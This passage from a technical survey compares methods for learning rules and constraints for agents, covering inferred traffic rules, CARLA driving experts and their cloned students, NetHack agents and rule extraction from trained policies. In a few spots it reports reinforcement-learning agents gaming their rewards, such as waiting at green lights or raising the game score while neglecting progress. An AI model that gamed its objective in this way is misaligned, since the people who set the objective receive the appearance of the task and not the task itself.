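| Car, push box | 0.5 / 24.6 | 0.4 / 18.7 | 0.7 / 48.7 |

Rules learned from the other robot worked reasonably well in some cases, though the car's reward for reaching goals fell by two thirds. Rules learned from the other task did much worse. The rules from pushing boxes were so strict that the robots achieved almost nothing when they had to reach a goal, while those from reaching goals were too loose for pushing boxes and roughly doubled the cost. The hazards were equally forbidden in both tasks, so the rules must have captured part of the task along with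 the constraint.

The same thing happened with human drivers in highD, the German motorway recordings. The learned rules kept cars on the road and reduced collisions compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and even compared with a hand-designed reward that penalised leaving the road and colliding. But they also included a minimum speed of 20.67, which is about 74 km/h if the unit is metres per second, presumably because the drivers in the data had no reason to go slower. A car that obeyed this rule in a traffic jam would crash. Baert and colleagues themselves question another rule, which pushes the car towards the left lane.

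### Rules about the order of events

All these rules can be checked one state or action at a time. A rule such as "press the button before crossing" also depends on what happened earlier, because the state in front of the crossing may look the same whether or not the robot has pressed the button.

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, infer such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates formulas, and gives each formula $\varphi$ the score

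$$F(\varphi) = (\text{share of the learner's episodes that violate } \varphi) \times \mathbb 1[\text{every demonstration satisfies } \varphi]$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the robot that ignores the lights, "never enter on red" scores 0.75. The robot violates "wait at least once" in every episode, but that formula scores 0 because the oracle has no red light to wait for in a quarter of its own episodes. Longer formulas lose points. A reinforcement learner then trains under the highest-scoring formula, with an extra input that tracks which parts of the formula it has already satisfied. Its new episodes are used in the next round of scoring.

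In one navigation task, the agent had to stay away from red regions and avoid blue ones until it reached a green one. The learned formula nearly matched the true rule in structure and distances. For example, it required a distance of 0.205 from red regions instead of 0.2.

ILCL had the lowest violation rates of the methods tested, but they still reached 32.5% in the training environments and 63.3% when a gripper had to insert a peg into holes tilted at new angles. The inferred rule was probably not the main cause of these violations. In a test of one formula learned for the peg task, episodes that obeyed it broke the true rule only 11.2% of the time. Cho and colleagues mainly blame the multiplier, which lets the policy trade violations for reward, and the strict count, which treats a whole episode as a violation if a single time step breaks the rule.

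### Learning from accident reports

Records of violations make the identification problem easier, because they show directly what is dangerous. In *World2Rules* (2026), Wang, Patrikar and Scherer combined aviation incident reports with recordings of routine airport traffic. A language model turned the reports into logical facts, and a vision-language model did the same for images of normal operations. Popper then searched for rules that covered the incidents and none of the normal scenes. One of the 15 resulting rules says that aircraft A and B risk a collision if B is landing on a runway that A is crossing:

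```
collision(A, B) :- landing_runway(B, R), cross_runway(A, R).
```

The models often extracted wrong facts, so Wang and colleagues first ran Popper on pairs of one report and one normal scene, and discarded any pair for which it found no consistent rule. They then merged the remaining pairs one at a time, dropping examples that contradicted those already accepted.

They tested the rules on 44 dangerous and 44 safe examples. With 300 reports, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of dangers found, was 94.0%. Popper scored 50.8% when run once on all the extracted facts, so the filtering made a large difference. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, scored 70.4% when it wrote rules from the reports alone, but this comparison is less informative because GPT-4o had no data on normal operations. With only 10 reports, the full system scored 52.5%.

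The final rules raised no false alarms but missed five of the 44 dangers, or about 11%. People had chosen the 13 predicates in advance and written the facts for the test examples by hand. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with the rules. An agent trained with them would receive no penalty in the situations that the rules miss.

### Skipping the rule altogether

A learner can also combine demonstrations and reward without stating a rule. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, proposed SCOPIL, which maximises the task reward while keeping the cloning loss on the demonstrations under a limit. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, the problem is

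$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\le\delta$$

A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. In the experiments, the agent had to tilt a board to roll a ball into a hole while keeping the ball above a line and outside a circle. The table compares SCOPIL with two other methods. ICRL (inverse constrained reinforcement learning) infers a cost by training a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. SAC (soft actor-critic) is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that receives no information about the constraints.

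| Average per game | SCOPIL | ICRL | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the line | 0.045 | 0.52 | 1.11 |
| Violations of the circle | 0.042 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| All violations | 0.087 | 1.54 | 1.99 |
| Reward | −13.46 | −11.88 | −11.31 |

SCOPIL had about 18 times fewer violations than ICRL but earned a somewhat lower reward. Some of its remaining violations may have been unavoidable, because the test games used the same starting positions as the 40 demonstrations, and in one of those the ball already broke the circle rule at the start. Reusing these positions also means the test provides little evidence about performance in new situations. In a harder maze with seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL averaged 1.71 violations per game, but Papadopoulos and Vouros did not test the other methods there.

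The cloning loss is an imprecise substitute for a rule. If $\delta$ is above about 0.10, the crossing robot could satisfy the constraint and still run every red light.

### When an inferred rule is better than a clone

An inferred rule is most useful when the agent's goals or surroundings will change. "Never enter on red" is still correct on a map with six roads and a goal in another corner, while a neural clone may have no relevant training data for that map. Existing experiments only partly test this advantage. The papers on ILCL, SCOPIL and one-class trees do not test a plain clone, and in CoCoRL's grids the idealised imitator performed equally well with new goals.

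The loop also needs a simulator, because its first step deliberately trains an agent that breaks the rule. It usually needs the expert's true reward as well. If the expert avoids a steep road to save its battery, but our reward counts only steps, the loop will infer a rule that forbids steep roads.

Mistakes in the inferred rule can be more harmful than mistakes in a clone. Suppose neither the demonstrations nor the original simulator includes flashing red lights, and the inferred rule covers only steady ones. A clone might still stop at a flashing light because it looks similar to a steady one. But if a robot trains by reward under the inferred rule in a new simulator with flashing lights, it gains a point each time it drives through one, so it will learn to drive through them.

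As with ILP, inferring the rules is worth this risk mainly when nobody can read the expert's rules. If the inferred rules are readable, a person could delete the minimum speed from the motorway rules before any car had to obey it.

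## Imitating hand-written experts in driving simulators and NetHack

If an expert is a program with readable code, researchers can read its rules instead of inferring them. Researchers have used such programs to teach neural networks to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic, and to play the computer game NetHack. Others have trained agents by reward in the same two environments. The hand-written experts are not oracles, because they sometimes break the rules or lose the game.

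### A teacher that reads the simulator's memory

PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver, is a common teacher in CARLA. It searches the map for a route, adjusts the route to avoid stationary obstacles, and brakes if it predicts a collision from the exact positions and motion of other road users. The simulator provides all this information directly. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that PDM-Lite also has access to the type and configuration of the upcoming dangerous scenario, and has special rules for some of these scenarios.

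Researchers record PDM-Lite's driving along with the sensor data, then train a student to reproduce the driving from the sensor data alone. This approach is called "learning by cheating", after the paper that introduced it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes from this and related work that the design of the supervision matters as much as the network's architecture.

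The main measure in CARLA is the driving score. It multiplies route completion $RC$, the percentage of the route that the car covers, by a factor $p_j$ below 1 for each of its $m$ infractions:

$$DS = RC \times \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j$$

Jaeger and colleagues give 0.65 as the median factor. At this value, a car that completes the route scores 65 with one infraction and 42 with two. A car can also score higher by stopping early. One that commits infractions 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way along the route scores 18 if it finishes, but 26 if it stops just before the second infraction.

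Two benchmarks use this score. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with between 5 and 21 dangerous scenarios, such as another car running a red light. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres with one scenario each. PDM-Lite scores 73 on Longest6 v2 and 97.0 on Bench2Drive. It completes every Longest6 route, so it loses all 27 missing points to infractions. One infraction with a factor of 0.65 on about three of every four routes would have the same effect. A perfect clone would copy all of PDM-Lite's infractions, though many of them are for driving too slowly, which is less serious than a collision.

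### Actions that the student cannot explain

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) examines why students score so far below PDM-Lite. Its student, TransFuser v5 (TFv5), drives with cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. After training on PDM-Lite's recordings, TFv5 scored only 22.5 on Longest6 v2.

They identified three kinds of asymmetry between the expert and the student. Visibility asymmetry arises when the expert reacts to something the student can't see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. Uncertainty asymmetry arises because the expert knows the exact speed of every vehicle and can safely leave small gaps, while the student has to estimate speeds and may misjudge the same gap. Intent asymmetry arises because the expert, PDM-Lite, follows a detailed route, while the student, TFv5, receives only the coordinates of one target point ahead.

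More recordings don't fix a visibility asymmetry. For example, fog might hide a traffic light from the crossing robot's camera but not from the oracle. If the light is red on half of all arrivals, then over two visits the oracle waits once and moves forward twice, on average. The recordings therefore pair the foggy image with "wait" a third of the time and with "forward" two thirds of the time. A clone that reproduces these frequencies exactly will enter on red at one foggy crossing in three, and one that always picks the more common action will do so at one in two.

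A more careful teacher could treat every hidden light as red and wait one step before going. If a green light stays green for that step, a student that remembers its last action can copy this teacher and never enter on red. But the teacher loses half a point on average at each foggy crossing.

Nguyen and colleagues changed PDM-Lite in a similar way and called the new expert LEAD. It ignores road users and traffic lights that the student's cameras can't see, taking darkness and weather into account. Because the student isn't given speed limits, LEAD drives no faster than the nearby traffic, even where the limit is higher. It also brakes for visible hazards nearby without waiting for a precise collision prediction, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming vehicles when it turns across their path.

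They then recorded a dataset of the same size and geographical coverage as before and trained TFv5 on it without changing the network. This alone raised the student's score by 11.5 points on Longest6 v2. The table also shows two later changes to how the student receives its route. Each result is an average over three trained networks.

| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TFv5 trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
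| TFv5 trained on LEAD | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| LEAD, target point moved to an earlier part of the network | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| LEAD, with three target points as well | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

The expert's own driving score hardly changed, staying at 73 on Longest6 v2 and moving from 97.0 to 96.8 on Bench2Drive, so a higher-scoring expert doesn't explain the student's gain. But the expert did become more careful. On Bench2Drive, the share of routes it completed without any infraction rose from 92.3% to 96.6%. On Longest6 v2, it kept the same score while completing 93% of the distance instead of 100%, so it must have lost fewer points to infractions. Part of the student's improvement may come from copying a more cautious driver, regardless of what the student could see. The experiment changed the expert's information and its safety margins together, so it can't separate the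 two effects.

An expert that ignores traffic lights outside the camera's view could drive through a red one, and its student would learn to do the same. If the rule against running red lights must never be broken, either the expert should wait whenever the student cannot tell whether going is allowed, or the student needs a better sensor.

### Chasing the next target point

After this change, TFv5 still had two common failures. If the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path sometimes failed completely. If the point was in the next lane, the car steered straight for it and ignored the traffic in between. Both failures happened even in clear weather and light traffic, when the camera images were easy to interpret.

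Nguyen and colleagues traced part of the problem to a small recurrent unit near the end of the network. This unit introduced the target point only after the network had processed the scene, and used it for steering but not for speed. They removed the unit and supplied the target point alongside the sensor features, so that the network could process it together with information about other vehicles and obstacles. They also added the previous and next target points to give the student the approximate direction of the route.

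Infractions per 100 kilometres generally fell with each improvement. The eight categories included collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and leaving the lane. The exception was route deviations, which rose after the changes to the target point because the car no longer steered sharply back towards it after leaving the route. That sharp steering was dangerous in traffic, but it was also a crude way of recovering from mistakes.

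### Two points behind the teacher, with four times the failures

The final student, TransFuser v6 (TFv6), was also trained on 73 hours of driving instead of 40, and its best version added radar. It scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95.2 on Bench2Drive, where its expert scored 96.8.

On Bench2Drive, the student completed 86.8% of the routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the expert, so it failed about four times as often. Its driving score is still almost as good as the expert's, because a single infraction on a short route leaves most of the score intact. Anyone who needs the car to obey a hard rule should compare failure rates instead, preferably for each kind of infraction separately.

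The student was much weaker in an unfamiliar town. Town13 has routes of about 12 kilometres, each with roughly 100 scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of the score that adjusts the infraction factor for distance, to avoid rewarding cars that stop early. The student, TFv6, scored 4.0 without training data from the town and 14.7 with it, while the expert, PDM-Lite, scored 58.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to known limits of cloning, such as accumulating errors, and suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as remedies.

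Most CARLA benchmarks reuse scenarios from training, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduced 200 routes with 17 new kinds of scenario to test this, and found that seven recent driving models relied heavily on shortcuts.

### A reward that makes waiting cheap

Jaeger and colleagues trained a driver, CaRL, entirely by reward. Like PDM-Lite, it has access to the true state, which it receives as a map of the road, vehicles and lights seen from above. It doesn't get PDM-Lite's advance information about the scenarios. The learning algorithm is PPO, and the reward at each time step is

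$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step, and the factors $p_{t,i}$ reduce the reward for minor infractions such as speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and subtracts $T = 1$ from the reward.

The crossing robot's route has 50 rows, and each would earn two points. If the robot ran the red light at row 18, it would forfeit the 64 points for the remaining rows plus the extra point. If it ran the one at row 37, it would forfeit 27 points in total. Waiting at either light would lose it almost nothing, since it can still collect every point later, slightly discounted. The robot would therefore no longer earn more task reward by running the light. The penalty shrinks towards the end of the route, so for a violation in the last few metres the robot would lose little more than $T$.

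Earlier reward-trained drivers in CARLA used a more detailed reward. One of them, Roach, received points at every step for matching the speed, position and direction set by a simple rule-based planner. A car stopped at a red light matched the target speed exactly and kept earning points, while driving through a green light was riskier, so early in training the agent sometimes learned to wait at green lights until they turned red. In many training runs it eventually stopped doing this, but it still slowed down when approaching a green light.

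The detailed reward also prevented Jaeger and colleagues from scaling up the training. With 256 samples per network update, the agent got a driving score of 34 with Roach's reward and 21 with the simpler one. With 1,024 samples, its score fell to 2 with Roach's reward, because it learned not to drive at all on many routes, but rose to 38 with the simpler reward. Large updates allow many simulators to run in parallel, and with 300 million samples CaRL reached 64 on Longest6 v2.

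The closest comparison with cloning in these experiments is PlanT, a network that Jaeger and colleagues trained to copy PDM-Lite from the true positions of objects. PlanT scored 62, two points below CaRL. It learned from about 470,000 recorded states, while CaRL needed over 600 times as many samples, though CaRL's network was smaller and ran about twice as fast. PlanT completed 96% of the route distance, compared with 82% for CaRL, which often missed motorway exits but had fewer collisions. So when both learners knew the true state, cloning and reward led to similar total scores but different mistakes.

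On nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded human driving, CaRL had a clearer advantage. The best possible score in the table is 100. In the first column the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, and in the second they react to the car.

| Driver | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL (reward) | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
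| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.6 | 76.1 |

The imitation learners lost seven to nine points when the traffic reacted, but unlike CaRL, they had not trained with both reactive and non-reactive traffic. The hand-written program scored highest in both.

Reward training can also produce a better teacher. *PlanRL* (2026) describes a reward-trained expert that scored 8 to 21 points above a rule-based driver called Autopilot on older CARLA benchmarks, with fewer red-light infractions. Those benchmarks have slower traffic than Longest6 v2, so the result doesn't show that the new expert would beat PDM-Lite.

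### Human drivers and a reward for safety

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined learning from demonstrations with learning by reward, because demonstrations are plentiful in ordinary traffic, where a good reward is hard to write, but scarce in rare dangerous situations, where a good reward is easier to write. The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The cars' perception systems supplied the positions of vehicles, roads and traffic lights, so the learners did not have to interpret camera images.

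Their method, BC-SAC, adds a cloning objective to the reinforcement learning algorithm SAC. The reward only penalises coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, so the agent has to learn everything else, including making progress and obeying traffic rules, from the demonstrations. They compared BC-SAC with plain cloning, with SAC alone, and with MGAIL, an imitation method that trains the agent in the simulator to visit the same states and take the same actions as the human drivers. The table shows the percentage of ten-second test drives in which the vehicle collided or left the road, after training on the most difficult tenth of the data. Progress is relative to the human driver.

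| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all drives | Progress, all drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8 ± 0.8 | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2 ± 1.0 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 97% |
| SAC | 4.3 ± 0.5 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6 ± 0.3 | 2.8 ± 0.3 | 88% |

On the hardest drives, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and less than half as often as the clone. Across all drives, MGAIL had slightly fewer failures than BC-SAC and made more progress. Much of the benefit apparently came from practice in the simulator, even without a reward. BC-SAC also drove less far than the humans, which may have made some collisions easier to avoid. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety.

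The failure rate is a poor measure of whether agents obey traffic lights, because running a red light counts as a failure only if the car then hits something or leaves the road. In a sample of 40 failures per method, BC-SAC had one collision after running a red light and MGAIL had two.

### Reward training with a camera

CaRL and BC-SAC both receive descriptions of the scene that a real car would first have to extract from its sensors. A driver that learns by reward from camera images avoids the mismatch between teacher and student. In the fog, for instance, the robot would collect penalties for driving on and could learn to wait. But the simulator has to render every image, so trials take much more computation.

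In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) first trained a vision-language model to imitate the expert by predicting its path and speed from one camera. They then froze the model and used PPO, with CaRL's reward, to learn small corrections to its predictions. Training took about six days with 64 copies of CARLA running at once. It raised the score on Longest6 v2 from 18.4 to 39.9 and the share of routes completed successfully from zero to 25%.

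This took 100 million samples. A run with 10 million samples and smaller updates reached only 12.7, worse than the clone it started from, so a comparison at that budget would have favoured cloning.

The results on traffic rules are less encouraging. SimLingo, a clone with the same type of vision-language model as one version of CLEAR, handled 82.5% of Bench2Drive's traffic-sign scenarios correctly, compared with 67.9% for that version of CLEAR. CLEAR was better at overtaking and giving way, and its total driving score was slightly higher. A missing penalty can't explain the gap on traffic signs, since running a red light or a stop sign ended the training episode. The two clones may have differed before reward training began, so the gap doesn't prove that reward training caused the lower score, but it is a reason to report traffic rules separately.

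The next table lists the scores on Longest6 v2 from Jaeger, Nguyen, Shi and their colleagues. Think2Drive is a model-based learner that practises in a learned model of CARLA. Its low score comes from a reproduction by Jaeger and colleagues, who had to guess several settings that the original paper omits.

| Driver | Input | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | true state and scenario details | hand-written | 73 |
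| LEAD | true state, limited to the student's view | hand-written | 73 |
| CaRL | true state | reward | 64 |
| PlanT | true state | clone of PDM-Lite | 62 |
| TFv6, best version | cameras, LiDAR, radar | clone of LEAD | 62 |
| TFv6, cameras only | cameras | clone of LEAD | 43 |
| CLEAR | one camera | clone, then reward | 40 |
| TFv5 | cameras, LiDAR | clone of PDM-Lite | 23 |
| Roach | true state | reward | 22 |
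| CLEAR before reward training | one camera | clone | 18 |
| Think2Drive | true state | reward, with a learned model | 7 |

Shi and colleagues describe CLEAR as the new state of the art on this benchmark, but their comparison leaves out TFv6, which scored higher even when it used only cameras. TFv6 could see in all directions, though, while CLEAR had one camera. Shi and colleagues also report a score of 13 for SimLingo, while Nguyen and colleagues report 22. Since two measurements of the same driver can differ this much, small gaps between scores are weak evidence that one driver is better than another.

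The table doesn't show which method of learning is better either. The best clone that uses sensors scores within two points of the best reward-trained driver, even though the reward-trained driver receives the true state. Reward training more than doubled a weak clone's score, and a better teacher and better use of the target points together nearly doubled TFv5's score. Nobody has yet reported applying CLEAR's reward training to TFv6 on this benchmark, which is the obvious next experiment.

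Students on Bench2Drive also learned from different teachers. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that many older students learned from Think2Drive and newer ones from PDM-Lite, which is much stronger. A newer student's lead may therefore be due to its teacher.

### A reward-trained teacher for a camera-based student

*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. It trains a teacher by reward in a fast simulator that represents the scene as maps and boxes and renders no images. The student, a camera-based network that has already learned from human drivers, then drives in a realistic simulator, and the teacher provides the path it would take from each state the student reaches. This is interactive imitation, as in DAgger, with a trained policy as the expert.

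Fine-tuning in this way raised one student's driving score from 26.5 to 41.8 and another's from 3.9 to 37.1 in AlpaSim, a simulator based on real recordings. These scores aren't comparable with those in CARLA. Further cloning of human drivers lowered the first student's score to 12.8. Although fine-tuning raised that student's score, its rate of at-fault collisions also rose, from 10.2% to 23.4%, while its average distance per infraction nearly doubled. The car may have had more collisions because it drove further, but both numbers matter to a passenger.

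In a separate test without images, the method matched training the student directly on reward, using about a thousandth as many student interactions with the simulator. This matters because simulating the student takes a lot of compute, but the count presumably excludes the trials that trained the teacher. Querying the teacher in the student's own states deals with covariate shift, but the teacher still sees things that the fog hides from the student.

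### AutoAscend and its clones

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a game in which a character explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects. A game can last many thousands of moves, and winning requires completing a long quest. AutoAscend, a hand-written program, won the 2021 NetHack Challenge, and *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) reports that hand-written programs took the top places, ahead of all the neural agents.

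AutoAscend keeps its own record of the game and updates it from the screen. Its general strategy is to stay on the first dungeon level until the character reaches experience level 8, then descend quickly. Within this plan, it switches between many smaller strategies, including a solver for a box-pushing puzzle and a routine for obtaining a magic sword. It does best when the character starts as a Valkyrie, a strong fighter.

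*NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) uses behaviour cloning to train neural networks on AutoAscend's play. It studies two additions to a plain clone: access to the hierarchy of strategies that AutoAscend's programmers designed, and transformers, networks that can take a longer history into account. These address two plausible causes of the gap between the bot and its clones, since a record of screens and keystrokes omits both the strategy the program was following and the information it had stored. If AutoAscend turns left because it recorded an altar there 500 moves ago, a clone given only the current screen lacks the information that explains the turn.

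This is a form of privileged information, even though the bot and the clone see the same screen. Unlike the hidden traffic light, some of this information could be worked out from earlier screens by a learner with enough memory. If the expert's source code is available, researchers can also have it record its current strategy along with each action.

Small errors also add up in such a long game. If a clone has a 0.1% chance of heading downstairs too early at each of 1,000 moves on the first level, it will do so in 63% of its games.

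### Higher scores without getting closer to winning

Agents trained by reward don't inherit AutoAscend's strategy, so they depend on a good reward. Victories are too rare to learn from, so researchers have usually rewarded increases in the game's score, which counts things like killing monsters and finding gold. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports agents whose scores were still rising after 30 billion training samples. The scores also depended heavily on the starting character. Monks, who start out good at unarmed combat, scored much higher than Rangers or Archaeologists.

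A higher score doesn't necessarily bring an agent closer to winning. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low. Its experiments train language agents with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and measure both their score and their progress through the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that raised the score while neglecting the progress it was supposed to encourage.

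*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) rewards the agent for exploring new parts of the map instead of for its score. An agent can increase its score forever on the first level, but that level's map is finite, so an agent rewarded for exploring must eventually go deeper to keep earning reward. The paper still calls NetHack unsolved.

These experiments show how hard it is to copy a large program that plans and remembers, and how easily a reward can miss the purpose of a task. They don't measure how often agents break rules, because NetHack has no rule that an agent must obey even when obeying lowers its score. A clone's lower score could come from one fatal habit or from thousands of slightly worse choices.

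AutoAscend's rule of staying on the first level until experience level 8 could serve as a substitute. Researchers could count how often a clone leaves early and compare this with how often AutoAscend does, for example by falling through a trapdoor. They could then repeat the test on a clone after further reward training, to see whether it still follows the rule when breaking it earns a higher score.

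## Testing whether a trained policy has learned the rule

A clone of AutoAscend that never leaves the first level early might be tracking its experience level, as AutoAscend does, or it might just stay for about as many moves as AutoAscend usually needs. Counting violations can distinguish these explanations only if the two strategies lead to different behaviour in some of the test games.

The same problem can arise at the crossings. Suppose the robot's clone has learned these two rules:

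```
wait(S) :- row(S, 17), red(C, S).
wait(S) :- row(S, 36), red(C, S).
```

The clone waits in row 17 or row 36 if the next light is red. On the training map, with crossings at rows 18 and 37, the oracle waits in the same states, so both collect the same reward and never break the rule. Neither more demonstrations from this map nor reinforcement learning on it would distinguish them. They differ only when the map changes, for example when the first crossing moves to row 25.

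| Robot's position | First crossing | Next light | Oracle | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 17 | row 18 | red | wait | wait |
| row 17 | row 18 | green | forward | forward |
| row 17 | row 25 | red | forward | wait |
| row 24 | row 25 | red | wait | forward |

On the new map, the clone sometimes stops in row 17 for no reason, and it runs the light at row 25 in half of its episodes.

A preference for short programs helps only by luck. Popper would return the true rule on the training map because the location-based version needs two rules instead of one. If the map had a single crossing, both versions would be equally short.

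### Extracting rules from a network

If we could turn a trained network into readable rules, we could look for "row 17" among the conditions. Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, tried this in Wumpus World, a grid game in which an agent must fetch gold and leave without falling into a pit or meeting a monster, the Wumpus. The agent senses a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the Wumpus. The researchers compared a hand-written logic agent that records which cells must be safe with three DQNs: a basic one, one with stronger incentives to explore, and one that also had a memory of where it had sensed danger.

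All four agents played the same 10,000 games. For each agent, Pawlicki and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict its actions from what it currently sensed, and read each path through the tree as a rule. They measured the similarity of two rules with condition sets $A$ and $B$ as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

and counted a match at 0.6 or above.

| Agent | Games won | Games survived | Extracted rules | Matches with the logic agent |
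|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic DQN | 31.5% | 71.7% | 12 | 4 |
| Exploring DQN | 38.0% | 79.0% | 12 | 5 |
| DQN with memory | 45.2% | 85.2% | 13 | 7 |
| Logic agent | 50.8% | 100% | 9 | – |

Pawlicki and colleagues conclude that the agents perform similarly but follow largely different rules. They overstate the similarity in performance, since the logic agent never died and the best DQN died in 15% of its games.

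The extracted rules did show a habit that can't be seen in the win rate. After bumping into a wall, the basic DQN turned away in only 83 of 2,030 cases and drove into the wall again in the rest. The penalty was 5 points for a bump and 1,000 for death, so it may have learned to hit the wall rather than enter an unknown cell.

But the trees predicted only about 70% of the agents' actions. We can check the logic agent's extracted rules against its source code, which contains a rule for shooting the Wumpus once its position is certain. The extracted rules don't include shooting, because the agent rarely did it. Missing rare actions is a serious weakness when the rule being tested rarely applies. For example, a tree that always predicts "forward" is correct for 98% of the crossing oracle's actions.

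A high number of matches is also weak evidence that an agent has learned the task. On a 7 × 7 grid, 16 of the 17 rules extracted from the DQN with memory matched, yet the DQN won 15% of its games while the logic agent won 64%. The threshold for a match is lenient, too. A rule for waiting on red would match a rule for waiting on green if they had four other conditions in common, since they would share four of their six distinct conditions.

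ILP can replace the decision tree. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, recorded the states and actions of trained agents and used the system ILASP to find the shortest rules that reproduce them. One agent was a DQN that drove a car through a junction. Its rules made speed depend mainly on the distance to crossing vehicles, and it accelerated only if nothing was in the way. To measure how well the rules fit, they define an activation rate for each action $a$:

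$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{times the agent takes } a \text{ and the rules imply } a}{\text{times the agent takes } a}$$

Calculating a separate activation rate for each action prevents thousands of forward moves from masking how poorly the rules may explain waiting. However, the rate ignores cases where the rules imply an action that the agent doesn't take. The rule "always wait" would have a perfect activation rate for waiting, so we also need to measure how often the agent waits when the rules predict it will.

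Neither method would detect the clone that waits in row 17 if all the recordings came from the training map. ILASP's result also depends on which predicates people choose. If they supply `enters` but not `row`, ILASP will return the correct traffic rule for a robot that never learned it. The recordings therefore have to include maps where the crossings are in different places.

Policies with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, are harder to summarise. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the states into regions and fits a linear formula for the action in each. It then refines these rules with DAgger, using the original policy as the expert. For a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, two rules performed as well as the network. Across nine tasks, though, matching the network's actions more closely did not always improve performance, because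 small differences add up over an episode.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest deploying the rules in place of the network. This avoids the problem of fidelity because the rules people inspect are the ones that control the car. They leave checking the rules against safety requirements to future work.

### Moving the crossing and changing the light

We can also test a policy without looking inside it, by changing a situation and checking that its action changes only when the rule requires it. For the crossing robot, two changes are enough to tell three policies apart. The first moves the robot and the crossing by the same number of rows, which should not change the action. The second turns a red light green, which should change the action from "wait" to "forward".

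| Policy | Same action after moving both? | Different action after changing the light? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the lights | yes | no |
| Waits in rows 17 and 36 | no | yes, on the training map |
| Oracle | yes | yes |

Software testers call such expectations metamorphic relations. They are useful when we don't know the correct output for each input but know how the outputs should relate. If we have an oracle, we can query it directly for the correct action in the changed state.

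*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with rule extraction. Its method, LEGIBLE, extracts rules from a DQN, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". It then rotates each rule to cover the other three directions and forces the agent to obey all four versions. If the agent then earns significantly more reward, it had learned the rule in some situations but failed to apply it in related ones.

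Five policies were tested in each of six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. In Pac-Man, between 8% and 16% of the generalised rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated sets. In the driving tasks the range was 5% to 16%, and randomly generated sets exposed more weaknesses in three of the five tasks. Because the significance threshold was 5%, a few per cent of the rule sets could have appeared to expose a weakness by chance. In one motorway task, enforcing the useful rules together raised the average reward from 48 to 194, while doubling the training time raised it only to 74.

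Tappler and colleagues define a weakness as lost reward, which is the wrong measure for the crossing rule. Forcing a robot to stop at red lights lowers its reward, so their test would not flag a robot that runs them. Counting violations instead would fix this. The method also discards rules that apply in less than 1% of states. The waiting rule applies in about 2% of states on the 50-row road, but it would apply in only 0.2% on a 500-row road with two lights.

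### New mazes for old imitators

Many standard benchmarks for imitation learning hardly change between training and testing. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, recorded one sequence of actions in the valley task and replayed it in 100 new episodes without looking at the state. The replayed sequence scored −104.9 on average, better than the −110 needed to count as solving the task.

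Their own benchmark, Labyrinth, keeps the training and test mazes separate. A program computes the shortest route through each maze, and learners see the maze as an image. In the main experiment, each method learned from 100 mazes of 5 × 5 cells, always starting at the lower left with the goal at the upper right. The table gives success rates for three of the six methods. IUPE infers the expert's actions from recorded states and its own practice.

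| Method | Training mazes | New mazes | Same walls, new start | Same walls, new start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 37% | 2% | 40% | 0% |
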